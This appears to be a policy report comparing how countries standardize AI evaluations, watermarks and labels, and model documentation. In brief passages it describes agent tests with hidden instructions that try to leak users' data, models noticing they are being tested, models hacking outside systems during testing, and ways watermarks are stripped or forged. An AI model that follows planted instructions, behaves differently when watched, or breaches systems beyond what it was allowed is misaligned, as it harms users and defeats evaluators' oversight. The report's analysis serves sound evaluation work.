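The number of attempts allowed can greatly change a model's measured success rate. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For *p* = 0.2, that is 20 percent with one attempt and 89 percent with ten, so two companies could publish very different but correct figures for the same model.

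Chance affects a model's score even when every setting is the same. If a model passes 46 percent of 156 tasks, the 95 percent margin of error is about plus or minus 8 percentage points, if the tasks are treated as a random sample of similar tasks. A five-point gap between two models may therefore be due to chance. NIST has published a statistical method that often measures this uncertainty more precisely than current techniques, and illustrated it with 22 models on three common benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

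NAAIMES recommends that scoring always match, but whether prompts should match depends on the purpose of the test. A business that wants to know which model works best with its existing prompt should give that prompt to every model. A regulator who wants to know the most a model can do needs the best prompt for each model, because a bad prompt can make a model look less capable than it is. In that case, the laboratories should put similar effort into finding good prompts, and should search on separate tasks from those used for the final score. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the tasks to tune the prompts and keeping the rest unseen until the end.

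### One model, several scores

Members of the network measured some of these effects by changing one setting at a time. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes how the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office gave hacking puzzles to two openly released models, labelled E and F. The puzzles came from Intercode, a benchmark with 79 tasks, and Cybench, which has 40 harder ones. In the basic setup, each model got ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, a temperature of 0.7, and tools for running Python programs and typing commands.

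Temperature had a large effect on only one of the models. When the teams raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried a much wider range of commands on Intercode, but its average score fell by about 39 percent. Model F was much less sensitive, probably because another setting limited it to the 64 most likely tokens at each step. Model E had no such limit, so a report that gave the temperature but not the limit would have made the two tests look more alike than they were. The exercise's own list of key findings mixes up the two models and attributes the decline to Model F.

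The prompt seemed to matter less. Model E solved 67.5 percent of Intercode with the basic prompt and 62.0 percent with a prompt that told it to reason step by step. Model F solved 56.5 percent with the basic prompt and 50.8 percent with a prompt that also included a worked example. Prompts had no significant effect in a statistical model covering all the settings, so these drops may be due to chance, but they could still mislead someone comparing published scores. If one laboratory had tested Model E with the reasoning prompt and another had tested Model F with the basic one, the gap between the models would have been 5.5 points, compared with 11 when both used the basic prompt.

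Taking away a tool also had little effect on scores, because the models found ways around it. Without the Python tool, for example, they ran Python by typing commands, but their token use on Intercode rose about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. With a much smaller token budget, the models would probably have run out before they finished, and removing the tool would have appeared to have a large effect on scores.

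Neither model gained much from a budget of more than a million tokens. Model E used all 2.5 million of its tokens on about 81 percent of the Cybench tasks it failed, but doubling the limit hardly helped because the model mostly repeated plans that had already failed. However, these models were weak at hacking and solved only about a tenth of the Cybench tasks. NAAIMES points evaluators to British research in which larger budgets raised success rates on hacking tasks. A token limit that is ample for one generation of models can therefore be too low to show what the next one can do.

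Many of the results also varied from one attempt to the next. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same with 39. The uncertainty fell as the test was repeated, up to about five attempts, and then leveled off.

Some failures came from the test setup rather than the models. The instructions for one Intercode task named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Both models failed another task all ten times, and in at least one of those attempts the test computer could not reach a file on the internet. The teams could open the same file in an ordinary browser, so a laboratory with a different network setup might have recorded a success.

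Evaluators now have a stronger reason to block models' internet access during testing. Taylor (2026) notes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had hacked other organizations' systems during testing. Blocking access is safer, but a laboratory that does so will not produce scores comparable with those of a laboratory that allows access unless the tasks work offline.

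### Testing in nine languages

The hacking experiments were half of the network's third joint exercise, which followed a pilot in November 2024 and a second exercise in February 2025. In the second exercise, Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led tests of how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

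The other half of the third exercise tested whether AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools, would help with fraud or leak private information. Singapore led this work, with teams from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The teams used 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. Others were innocent requests that involved a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's private data to a stranger.

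The agents were Model A, a large closed model, and Model B, a smaller, openly released one. Singapore ran the main tests using the same software, and the institutes then judged the results in the languages they knew. Model A behaved safely on about 33 to 57 percent of the tasks, depending on the language, and Model B on about 14 to 35 percent. Seah and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences, because they ran each combination of model and language only once and two percentage points equal about three tasks.

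Even with shared software and instructions, the teams found parts of the test hard to repeat consistently. They had to translate about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 simulated tools. If a translator changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail, and the agent's score would reflect the translation error. Coding habits also differ. Farsi programmers normally keep tool names in English, and reviewers found it tiring to check text that mixed English code with right-to-left Farsi.

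Grading caused as much trouble. Human graders disagreed about whether some requests were harmful, such as one to send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some graders forced themselves to choose between pass and fail, while others were quicker to mark a case as impossible to judge. Two further models, C and D, graded the same work. Depending on the language, Model C disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36 percent of tasks and Model D on 23 to 41 percent. Both were usually more lenient than the humans but were stricter in Mandarin, so no single adjustment could correct their grades in every language.

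The teams reported different figures for the same result. The Canadian chapter gives Model A's overall pass rate in English as 57.1 percent, and the French chapter gives 60 percent. The teams may have differed in how they treated cases that nobody could judge, and a common reporting form would reveal such choices.

### Guidance so far

The United States has drafted the most detailed official guidance on automated benchmarks, which software can run and score without a person checking each answer. NIST announced the draft, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026. The draft covers choosing a suitable benchmark, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results. Compliance is voluntary, and no particular benchmark is required. Researchers at Princeton urged NIST to treat reliability as a separate goal alongside accuracy. This matters because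 a model that solves each task half the time can have the same average score as one that solves the same half of the tasks every time.

The NAAIMES guide, published in July 2026, builds on the American draft. It tells evaluators to record the model version, the host, the exact version of the test code and all relevant settings, and to keep full logs of what the model did. But it covers only automated tests of models, leaving out tests of safeguards, studies of how models tend to behave, and studies of uplift (how much a model improves a person's ability to do something). It also leaves the special problems of testing agents to other documents. A regulator would learn the most from these omitted tests about whether a model could help someone build a weapon or act dangerously by itself.

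The network plans to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In the United States, NIST opened a draft on uplift to comments until February 22, 2027 (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

A different approach is to standardize only how companies report their tests. STREAM, a standard that researchers proposed in August 2025, lists what an AI company should disclose about its tests for chemical and biological dangers: why each test is relevant to a real threat, how the company built and scored it, how hard it tried to get the model to perform well, how people did on the same tasks, and how the company reached its conclusion. STREAM does not specify which tasks to use or what score would be too dangerous. A company could follow it fully and still use an easy test, but readers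 would be able to see that the test was easy.

The network's members agree that such reports should let others repeat a test. They do not agree on how much freedom a report template should allow, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. A rigid template makes reports easy to compare but may have no place for the details of an unusual test.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, and leaves the details to technical standards, which a joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is writing. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) examines robustness, which roughly means that a system keeps performing well when conditions change. The only international standard on robustness that the EU had adopted gave a general overview of methods for neural networks, the type of software behind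 most modern AI. It did not specify which changes a system must withstand or how much worse it may perform.

Tamponi and colleagues doubt that one test could evaluate every AI product. A filter that chooses videos for children should let nothing harmful through, even if it also blocks some harmless videos. A system that looks for shoplifters may raise some false alarms if it catches most thieves. The two systems therefore need different measures of success. Tamponi and colleagues propose shared terms and principles for all AI systems, separate standards for each field, and a collection of methods that companies could add to as the technology changes.

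### The trouble with a single test

Governments are starting to sponsor particular tests. In October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help US agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). CAISSI is the AI testing center at NIST. If every authority adopted the same test, companies would save money and regulators could compare models directly, but companies would also be more tempted to train their models for that test.

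Models can learn a test's questions, or just its usual format, from their training data, and then score higher than they would on unfamiliar tasks. Keeping the questions secret helps prevent this. NIST's AITE program scores models on common datasets that it keeps out of training data, according to CDO Magazine. But outsiders cannot check whether a hidden test is any good. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 without disclosing its metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Taylor, who runs an AI company and previously set up the American testing center, wants safety benchmarks to be public and easy to interpret.

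Both sides could get much of what they want if evaluators published their methods and a few sample questions but held back the rest. Canada's institute has suggested something similar. It favors openness about a test's purpose and method, with exceptions for dangerous datasets and ways of getting around a model's safeguards.

A model may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. In English, during the joint exercise, Model A appeared to notice at least twice that it was in a simulation, and Model B at least five times. One of them created a fake identity as instructed but warned that people should use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". A single worldwide test would make this worse, since a model would only have to recognize one set of clues.

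The joint exercise also shows how a shared test could mislead everyone in the same way. On the tasks about private information, Model B scored about 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the model was worse at carrying out the hidden malicious instructions in Farsi, rather than more careful, and they expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. A test that counts incompetence as safety would overrate such a model in every country that used it. If countries used several different tests, one of them would be more likely to reveal the mistake, just as a second drug regulator sometimes notices what the first one missed.

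AI tests also go out of date quickly. NAAIMES warns evaluators about saturated benchmarks, on which the best models all score so highly that the results no longer distinguish between them. The OECD can spend a year or more on a chemical test because the way fish respond to pesticides doesn't change in the meantime. A new AI model, however, may come out within months, and its developers may have worked specifically on what the last test measured.

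### Same reporting, different tasks

These objections are strongest against standardizing the tasks. A standard could instead cover the measurements and reports and let the tasks vary. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) takes a similar approach, giving organizations a common four-stage method for building their own tests.

Common reporting would help a lot even if nothing else were standardized. If laboratories keep full logs, another laboratory can regrade the old answers with its own scoring rules and estimate what the result would have been with fewer attempts or a smaller token budget. Seah and colleagues estimated results for smaller budgets by counting an attempt as a success only if the model had finished within the lower limit. This is an approximation, since a model told about the lower limit might have worked differently.

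Evaluation results can be converted to a lower limit on attempts and tokens, but nobody can tell from a test with one attempt and 100,000 tokens what the model would have done with ten attempts and a million. A common minimum for attempts and tokens would therefore be more useful than a fixed number. Laboratories with more money could exceed the minimum, and everyone could still calculate a comparable score at that level.

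But detailed reporting doesn't correct for differences in difficulty between benchmarks. In the joint exercise, the choice of benchmark affected success more than any other variable. Model E solved 67.5 percent of the Intercode tasks and 10.5 percent of the Cybench tasks with the same prompt, tools and budget. If two regulators had each used one of these benchmarks, they could not have compared their scores, even if both had fully reported their methods.

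The two regulators could learn more by also testing a second model that both knew. Model F scored 56.5 percent on Intercode and 8.2 percent on Cybench, so each regulator would have found that Model E was better at hacking, although the difference on Cybench is small enough to be chance. Regulators can use a shared reference model to rank other models, but not to tell whether any of them is dangerous. Comparing models with people helps more, because a regulator learns something from hearing that a model can do what only trained specialists could do before, whichever tasks the laboratory used. But the groups of people must also be comparable, since a model that outscores students may not outscore professionals.

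### Computer security certificates

Governments have tried common methods with varying tests before, when they certified the security of computer products. The US Department of Defense published its criteria, known as the Orange Book, in 1983. They focused mainly on protecting military secrets. Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands combined their criteria into a European set in the early 1990s, and Canada published its own in 1993. A company that wanted to sell one operating system to all these governments could face several evaluations of it.

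The governments merged the three sets into the Common Criteria, which first appeared in 1996 and became an international standard in 1999. Under this system, a company writes down the security features its product has and the threats it should resist. A laboratory checks the product against that document, and a national agency issues a certificate. The certificate can include a level from 1 to 7 for how thoroughly the laboratory checked. At level 1 the laboratory mostly tests whether the features work, while level 7 requires a mathematical model of the design.

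In 1998 Canada, France, Germany, Britain and the United States agreed to recognize one another's certificates. Australia and New Zealand joined in 1999, and a larger group of countries followed in 2000. The members accepted certificates up to level 4 and reviewed one another's certification agencies. As with the OECD's chemical tests, a government that accepted a certificate could still decide not to buy the product.

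The members thus shared a vocabulary, an evaluation method and a form of certificate, but companies could largely choose what the laboratory would check, which turned out to be a weakness. Two firewalls could both have level 4 certificates even if one company had claimed protection against far fewer threats. A high level meant that the laboratory had looked closely, but buyers could easily mistake it for a sign that the product was hard to break into. The higher levels also depended more on the evaluators' judgment, so it was harder to know whether laboratories in two countries had done equivalent work. Evaluations were also expensive, and so slow that a newer version might be on sale before the old one had its certificate.

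In 2014 the members, by then 26, narrowed the agreement. They now recognize certificates only up to level 2, unless the laboratory used a "collaborative protection profile", a detailed set of requirements that governments, companies and laboratories write together for one type of product, such as firewalls. Several European countries kept a separate agreement to recognize higher levels among themselves, especially for smart cards, where their laboratories had worked closely together on methods of attack.

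This history counts against letting the tasks vary completely. A shared method and a shared form did not make the certificates equivalent, and the members eventually agreed on what to test for each type of product. AI regulators who only want to learn from one another's results can use their own tasks if they report them fully. If they want to accept one another's results without repeating the tests, they will probably need shared tasks for each kind of danger, such as hacking or help with biological weapons. The domain-specific standards that Tamponi and colleagues propose would be a similar compromise.

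A set of hacking tasks for AI may not stay useful for years, as firewall requirements can. Regulators would have to replace the tasks regularly while still being able to compare new models with old ones. To make this possible, they could run a few models on both the old and the new tasks at each changeover and publish the two sets of scores together.

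## Watermarks and labels on AI-generated content

A social media platform that receives an AI-generated picture usually has nobody to ask about it, whereas two laboratories with different evaluation scores can ask each other what they did. The platform therefore relies on marks that the company behind the AI system left in the file. If the platform's software looks for a different kind of mark, the picture goes up without a label even though it was marked.

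### Four parts of marking

A visible label is a word or icon on or next to the content. People can read it without software, and a label inside the picture survives a screenshot. But a visible label is the easiest mark to remove, since anyone can crop it out or paint over it.

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture, such as the date and the type of camera. The main standard for metadata about a file's origin comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Software that follows the standard writes a record, called a manifest, of which tool made the picture, when, and whether the tool used AI. It also calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the whole record with a secret key. A reader's software checks the signature and calculates the hash again. If the new hash differs from the original,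 somebody has changed the file since it was signed. Editing programs that support C2PA can sign a new manifest that describes the edit and refers to the old one.

The signature shows who made the record, but it doesn't show that the picture is truthful. The record is also easy to lose, because a screenshot copies only the pixels and many platforms drop metadata when they compress an upload. A picture without a record could be a genuine photograph or a fake that somebody photographed off a screen.

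A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself. Google's SynthID, one of the best known, works on images, audio, video and text. For images, one neural network makes tiny changes across the pixels, and another learns to recognize them even after compression or cropping. For text, SynthID influences the choice of words. When several next tokens are plausible, the system uses a secret key to score each one and favors those with high scores. Someone with the key can then check whether a text contains more high-scoring tokens than chance would produce.

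Short texts offer too few word choices for a watermark to work. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) exempts text of fewer than 200 tokens. Translating or paraphrasing a longer text replaces the words that carried the watermark. An image watermark can survive a screenshot, but it may be lost if another AI model redraws the picture.

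The fourth part is the detector, the software that looks for the watermark. Each watermarking method normally needs its own detector. An intact watermark can be useless because the detector's owner has shut it down, restricted access to it or gone out of business. Bontcheva and colleagues therefore require companies that replace a detector to make sure the new one can read old watermarks, and companies that shut one down for good to hand it over to the authorities.

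### How often platforms show a label

In autumn 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube to test whether the platforms would label them. All five platforms had promised to label such content, and they correctly labeled 169 of the posts, or 33 percent. Pinterest did best, at 55 percent. TikTok labeled videos from its own AI tool but no others, while Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own tools.

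The results were somewhat better in March 2026, when Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* gives these rates:

| Platform | Share labeled in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

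Some of the failures came from mismatched formats. Meta sits on the C2PA coalition's steering committee, but its AI tool did not seem to add C2PA metadata. It used a metadata field from the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), Instagram recognized some of the tool's images as AI-generated, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. By contrast, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labeled everything from OpenAI's models.

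A common format would not have fixed the rest. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. The audits count labels, so they don't show whether a platform deleted a mark or read and ignored it. They also tested generators that mark their output, but someone who wants to deceive people can choose one that doesn't.

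Both audits took place before the labeling duties in California and the EU began in August 2026, so they show what voluntary promises achieved but not whether the laws work.

### What four jurisdictions require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider, the company behind an AI system, to mark the system's output so that machines can detect that it is AI-generated. The deployer, usually a business or organization using the system, must label deepfakes, which are images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Deployers must also label some text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These duties began on August 2, 2026, but systems already on the market had until December 2 to add machine-readable marks, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms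 Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

The code by Bontcheva and colleagues turns Article 50 into technical steps. Companies that sign it must generally put both signed metadata and a hidden watermark on images, audio and video, because no single technique is good enough. A watermark is enough for plain text, which cannot carry metadata.

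China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 1, 2025, under a set of measures and a technical standard, GB 45438-2025 (Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content*, 2025). The standard is the country's first mandatory one on AI at the national level, according to OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*. Files must contain metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated, names the provider and gives the content a number. Content that might mislead the public also needs a visible label. The government encourages watermarks but does not require them (Asia Growth Partners' *AI-Generated Content Labeling Measures*).

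California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026, and legislators rewrote much of it within weeks. The amending law, SB 1000 (CalMatters, 2026), requires a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio. The disclosure must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must also follow or work with widely recognized industry standards and be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. Metadata alone would probably fail that test, since a screenshot removes it. A watermark can usually hold only a short code, but the law lets the disclosure link to a permanent web page with the rest of the information.

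South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is less specific. Article 31 requires companies to indicate that generative AI produced their content and to make this clear to people when the result is hard to tell from reality. The Act does not prescribe a file format.

| | EU | China | California | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Deployer labels deepfakes and some text | Provider labels content that may mislead | Not required | Clear notice for realistic fakes |
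| Metadata | Signed, under the code | Required, with set contents | Hidden disclosure that fits industry standards | No set format |
| Watermark | Required by the code | Encouraged | Not named, but the disclosure must be very hard to remove | Not required |
| Detector | Free, under the code | Platforms check metadata | Free tool from each provider | None in the Act |
| AI-generated text | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

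The EU and California have similar requirements for providers, partly because the people writing them talked to each other. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (Office of Senator Josh Becker, 2026) quotes the chairs of the group that wrote the EU marking rules, who called those rules "aligned" with California's.

Duties for platforms vary much more. China's platforms must check metadata, label AI content and add information about its distribution. From January 1, 2027, large platforms in California must look for data about a file's origin, show it to users and avoid knowingly removing it. But the law covers only data that follows or works with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body (reprinted in GovBuddy, *AB 2713*, 2026). A platform could therefore ignore a company's private watermark. In the EU, the code only encourages platforms to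 preserve metadata. Under the draft guidelines on Article 50, a platform that only hosts other people's content is generally not a deployer (Garina, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, 2026).

This difference matters more than any difference in what providers must do. Indicator found that marks often went unseen even when the same company owned both the generator and the platform.

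### One picture in four places

Suppose someone uses an image generator to make a realistic picture of a real bridge in ruins. The picture is 1,024 pixels wide and 1,536 high, and people share it in all four places.

The provider can satisfy all the rules with one file if it adds the marks in the right order. It first puts a watermark in the pixels, then adds a visible label. According to Tech Jack Solutions, China requires the label's text height to be at least 5 percent of the image's shortest side, or about 51 pixels here. Next the provider writes the metadata China requires. It adds the C2PA manifest last, because the manifest's hash normally covers everything else in the file. The manifest can hold all the information California requires. These marks also meet South Korea's requirements.

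So the marks can sit together, and no jurisdiction forbids what another demands. The trouble starts when somebody else handles the file.

A French news site that publishes the picture as if it showed a real event must label it as a deepfake. If the provider left out the visible label and the site adds one, the pixels change and the hash no longer matches. The hash also stops matching if a Chinese platform adds distribution data to the metadata. The same happens if a Californian platform compresses the picture, even if it keeps every byte of the original manifest. In all three cases, a reader's software may warn of tampering, although each company did what the law requires or what platforms routinely do.

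Whoever changes the file can solve this by signing a new manifest that records the change, which C2PA already allows. California's ban on stripping data does not expressly require this, and the EU code only says that companies may replace metadata when needed to keep it accurate. A shared rule for passing files on, like the one drug regulators already have for forwarded reports, would therefore be more useful than further agreement on how to mark files in the first place.

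A visible label inside a picture also stays with it when it is shared, so the Chinese label would appear on screens in California, where no law requires it. This is a minor drawback, and Article 9 of China's measures lets users avoid it by requesting a copy without the visible label. The user must accept responsibility for labeling the copy, and the provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

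The marks could also contradict each other. If the bridge picture were a real photograph to which AI had added a crack, California's hidden disclosure would have to indicate that the system altered it, while a visible label reading "AI-generated" would suggest that the whole scene was invented. California's legislators declared in SB 1000 that conflicting visible and hidden information damages trust. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the same law removed an earlier duty to offer users a visible label.

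### Ten detectors and one photograph

Now suppose the bridge picture reaches a platform as a screenshot, with no metadata. Only a watermark can show where it came from, and the platform doesn't know whose watermark to look for. It could run every company's detector on every upload, but each detector would add its own false alarms.

If each detector wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine images, the chance that ten independent detectors all clear a genuine image is 0.99^10, or about 90.4 percent. The platform therefore wrongly flags about 9.6 percent of genuine images. With fifty detectors, it wrongly flags about 39 percent.

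Suppose 100,000 of a million uploaded images are AI-generated, and ten detectors together catch 90,000 of them. If each detector wrongly flags 1 percent of real photographs and their errors are independent, together they also flag about 86,000 of the 900,000 real photographs, which is nearly half of all flagged images. In practice, the errors may not be independent. If all ten detectors made mistakes on exactly the same images, they would together wrongly flag only 1 percent of real photographs.

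Platforms can't check one watermark detector's result by running another, as they usually do with unreliable tests, because each detector detects a different company's mark. If nine detectors find nothing, that is no evidence that a mark found by the tenth is a false positive.

A company can make its detector stricter, but the detector then misses more damaged watermarks. A simplified detector might check 100 places in an image against a secret pattern. A genuine image has a 50 percent chance of matching at each place, so it matches at about 50. A watermarked image damaged by editing might have a 70 percent chance of matching at each place.

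| Matches needed for a flag | Genuine images flagged | Damaged watermarks missed | Genuine images flagged by ten such detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | About 1% | About 3% | About 10% |
| 66 | About 0.1% | About 16% | About 1% |

Ten companies could bring the total false-positive rate back to about 1 percent if they all raised their thresholds, but they would miss about five times as many damaged watermarks. Each company would have little reason to accept more misses for the sake of the other nine. The EU code requires companies to measure their error rates but sets no maximum. Until recognized benchmarks exist, companies can use their own tests, so the error rates a platform adds up across ten detectors may not be comparable.

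From 2028, California will also require new cameras and phones covered by its law to be able to record where a picture came from. If a detector wrongly flagged a photographer's work, the photographer could then point to the camera's signed record, unless a platform had stripped it.

### One shared watermark or many

If every company used the same watermark, a platform would need only one detector. The false alarm rate would stay at 1 percent instead of rising with each added detector. Small platforms could afford to check every upload, and the watermarks in old pictures could still be read after the companies that generated them had closed.

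But anyone who learned to remove the shared watermark could remove it from every company's pictures. Methods for forging it would spread just as easily, so a politician's supporters could add it to a genuine photograph and dismiss the photograph as AI-generated. Many companies would also need to know how to add the watermark, so the method would be more likely to leak. A public detector can also help an attacker, who can keep making small changes to a picture until the detector stops flagging it. If the scheme failed, dozens of companies would have to replace it together, and billions of older pictures would still carry the broken watermark.

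Competing watermarks limit the damage when one fails, though perhaps not by much. In August 2026 Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen AI companies, found them for six and fooled all but one. Having many schemes gives little protection if most are weak. Some attacks also work on more than one scheme. For example, having another AI model redraw a picture may disturb whatever watermark it had. And an attacker can avoid the strongest watermark by using a generator with a weaker one, or none.

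The better argument for variety is that nobody knows yet which method is best. Bontcheva and colleagues call this an evolving challenge and allow companies to switch to a different technique, even a single one, if they can prove that it works at least as well. Unlike a railway gauge, a watermark has to withstand people who are trying to break it. Fixing one method in law now would risk the excess inertia that Farrell and Saloner describe, and each year of delay in replacing it would help those attackers.

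Companies would also struggle to agree on a single scheme, because whoever owned the winning watermark could control the detector and would have a head start on improving it. The bonus D is therefore large in this case.

### A common way to reach the detectors

The EU code takes a middle course. It leaves companies free to choose their watermarks but requires signatories to make the detectors work together by February 2, 2027. They can do this in four ways:

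- A standard access method lets a platform send a picture to the relevant detectors and understand their answers.
- A publicly readable "signpost" in the picture shows which detector to use.
- A group of companies runs a shared detector that others can join.
- Another solution achieves a comparable result.

A standard access method saves platforms from writing separate software for each company. It doesn't reduce false alarms if the platform still queries all ten detectors. A platform with 10 million uploads a day would then send 100 million queries, many containing people's private photographs. Bontcheva and colleagues require companies to delete each picture right after the check, and encourage them to accept a coded version that does not reveal what the picture shows.

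A signpost causes far fewer false alarms because a genuine photograph normally has no signpost, so no detector runs on it. If the signpost reader and the detector each made independent errors on 1 percent of genuine images, together they would wrongly flag only about 0.01 percent. However, the platform would miss more fakes. If the signpost and the watermark each independently remain readable after editing 95 percent of the time, the platform catches only about 90 percent of fakes.

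The signpost shares part of the weakness of a shared watermark. It has to be public, so attackers can study it, and if they remove it, every platform that relies on signposts alone will miss the picture. The damage is smaller because the company's own watermark is still there. A platform could check ordinary uploads for the signpost and run all the detectors only on the few pictures that spread widely or that a news organization asks about. A false alarm rate of 9.6 percent is tolerable if a person reviews each of a hundred flagged pictures, but not if software automatically labels a million.

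A shared detector lets companies set their thresholds together and aim for one overall error rate, which is hard to do when each company runs its own detector. But it needs rules for confidential information, and an attacker would have a single service to probe.

The weakness of the EU's approach is that each company may pick a different option. If Google chose an access method, OpenAI a signpost and a third company a shared detector, platforms would have to support all three. That is easier than supporting a different system for every company, but platforms would still lack one common way to find a detector. The code mentions public registries that could list detectors and explain how to use them, but it only encourages companies to fill them in. A compulsory registry with one format for questions and answers would solve most of this problem without requiring any company to change its watermark.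 The answers should include the detector's error rate so that platforms can interpret several answers together.

### Whether visible labels need to match

People read visible labels without software, usually in their own language, so there is little reason for labels in Seoul and Paris to use the same words.

The EU has nevertheless standardized part of the design. A label must use the capital letters "AI" as its main element, unless national language laws prevent this, but its color, size and style can vary. The EU also offers free icons, though companies may use equivalent ones instead. Tests with users in several EU countries found that icons with an explicit word such as "modified" were clearer and easier to notice, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). These results support choosing words carefully, but they don't show that every country needs the same words.

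China's standard also accepts "AI" in its text labels, as Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) notes. A label that combined a prominent "AI" with the Chinese for "generated" could probably satisfy both sets of rules. Viewers in Europe who couldn't read the Chinese would still recognize "AI".

Labels need to match in meaning more than in wording. If one system records "created" and "altered" separately while another records only "AI", a platform cannot turn the second record into an accurate label in any language. Labels also need to show how strong the evidence is, because someone whose photograph is among the 9.6 percent would much rather see "suspected" than "AI-generated". Under Article 6 of China's measures, a platform labels content as AI-generated if the metadata shows it, as possibly AI-generated if only the user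 declares it, and as suspected AI-generated if the platform finds other traces. The EU code requires detectors to report, where possible, whether a result came from metadata, a watermark or something else.

If metadata used common categories, a platform could display a label beside the picture in each viewer's local wording. That label would disappear in a screenshot, which is why the EU code prefers labels inside the content and accepts an overlay only if it works equally well. If a picture could mislead people wherever it is shared, a plain "AI" in the corner is still useful once the metadata and other labels are gone.

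## Model documentation

A hospital or bank that wants to build a product on an AI model needs to know things such as what data the developer trained it on, what it is for and where it fails. Developers put this information in model documentation, which they first wrote voluntarily and which the EU and California now require. Many of the questions are the same in both places, but the documentation is for different readers, so a developer may have to publish information in California that stays confidential under EU rules.

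### From model cards to legal duties

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposes a short standard document, the model card, with nine sections that include the model's intended use, its training data, and its test results for different groups of people. The paper's example card, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, gives separate error rates for men and women and for older and younger people.

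Developers adopted the term "model card" but often left out the awkward sections. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least.

| | Reader | Contents | Timing | What the developer may withhold |
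|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU documentation form | Regulators on request; companies building on the model | Design, size, uses, training, data, energy | Ready when the model goes on sale, then kept current | Everything, from the public; some fields, from some readers |
| EU training-data summary | Public | Types and sources of data | When the model goes on sale | Detail beyond the template |
| California SB 53 report | Public | Basic facts and uses; large developers add risk assessments | Before or at release | Trade secrets and security details, with an explanation |
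| California AB 2013 | Public | Twelve topics about training data | Before public use in California | No exception for trade secrets |
| G7 Hiroshima framework | Public | How the company manages risk | Not tied to a release | Anything, since it is voluntary |

The EU's *Model Documentation Form* shows which of three readers each field is for: the AI Office, national authorities, and "downstream providers", the companies that build products on the model. If a model has 730 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), the AI Office can get that figure, while the other two learn only that it is between 500 billion and 1 trillion. The AI Office can also get the amount of computation used in training to two significant figures, while national authorities get only the order of magnitude and downstream providers get no figure.

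The form is part of the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Under the code's documentation rules, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, companies keep the form in their own files. Downstream providers receive their part without asking and should get answers to further questions within 14 days. Regulators must request it, give a legal reason and ask only for what they strictly need. National authorities would mainly need the form to check high-risk systems built on another company's model. A June 2026 amendment postponed the duties for those systems to December 2027, according to Etemad (2026) in *SCITUS*.

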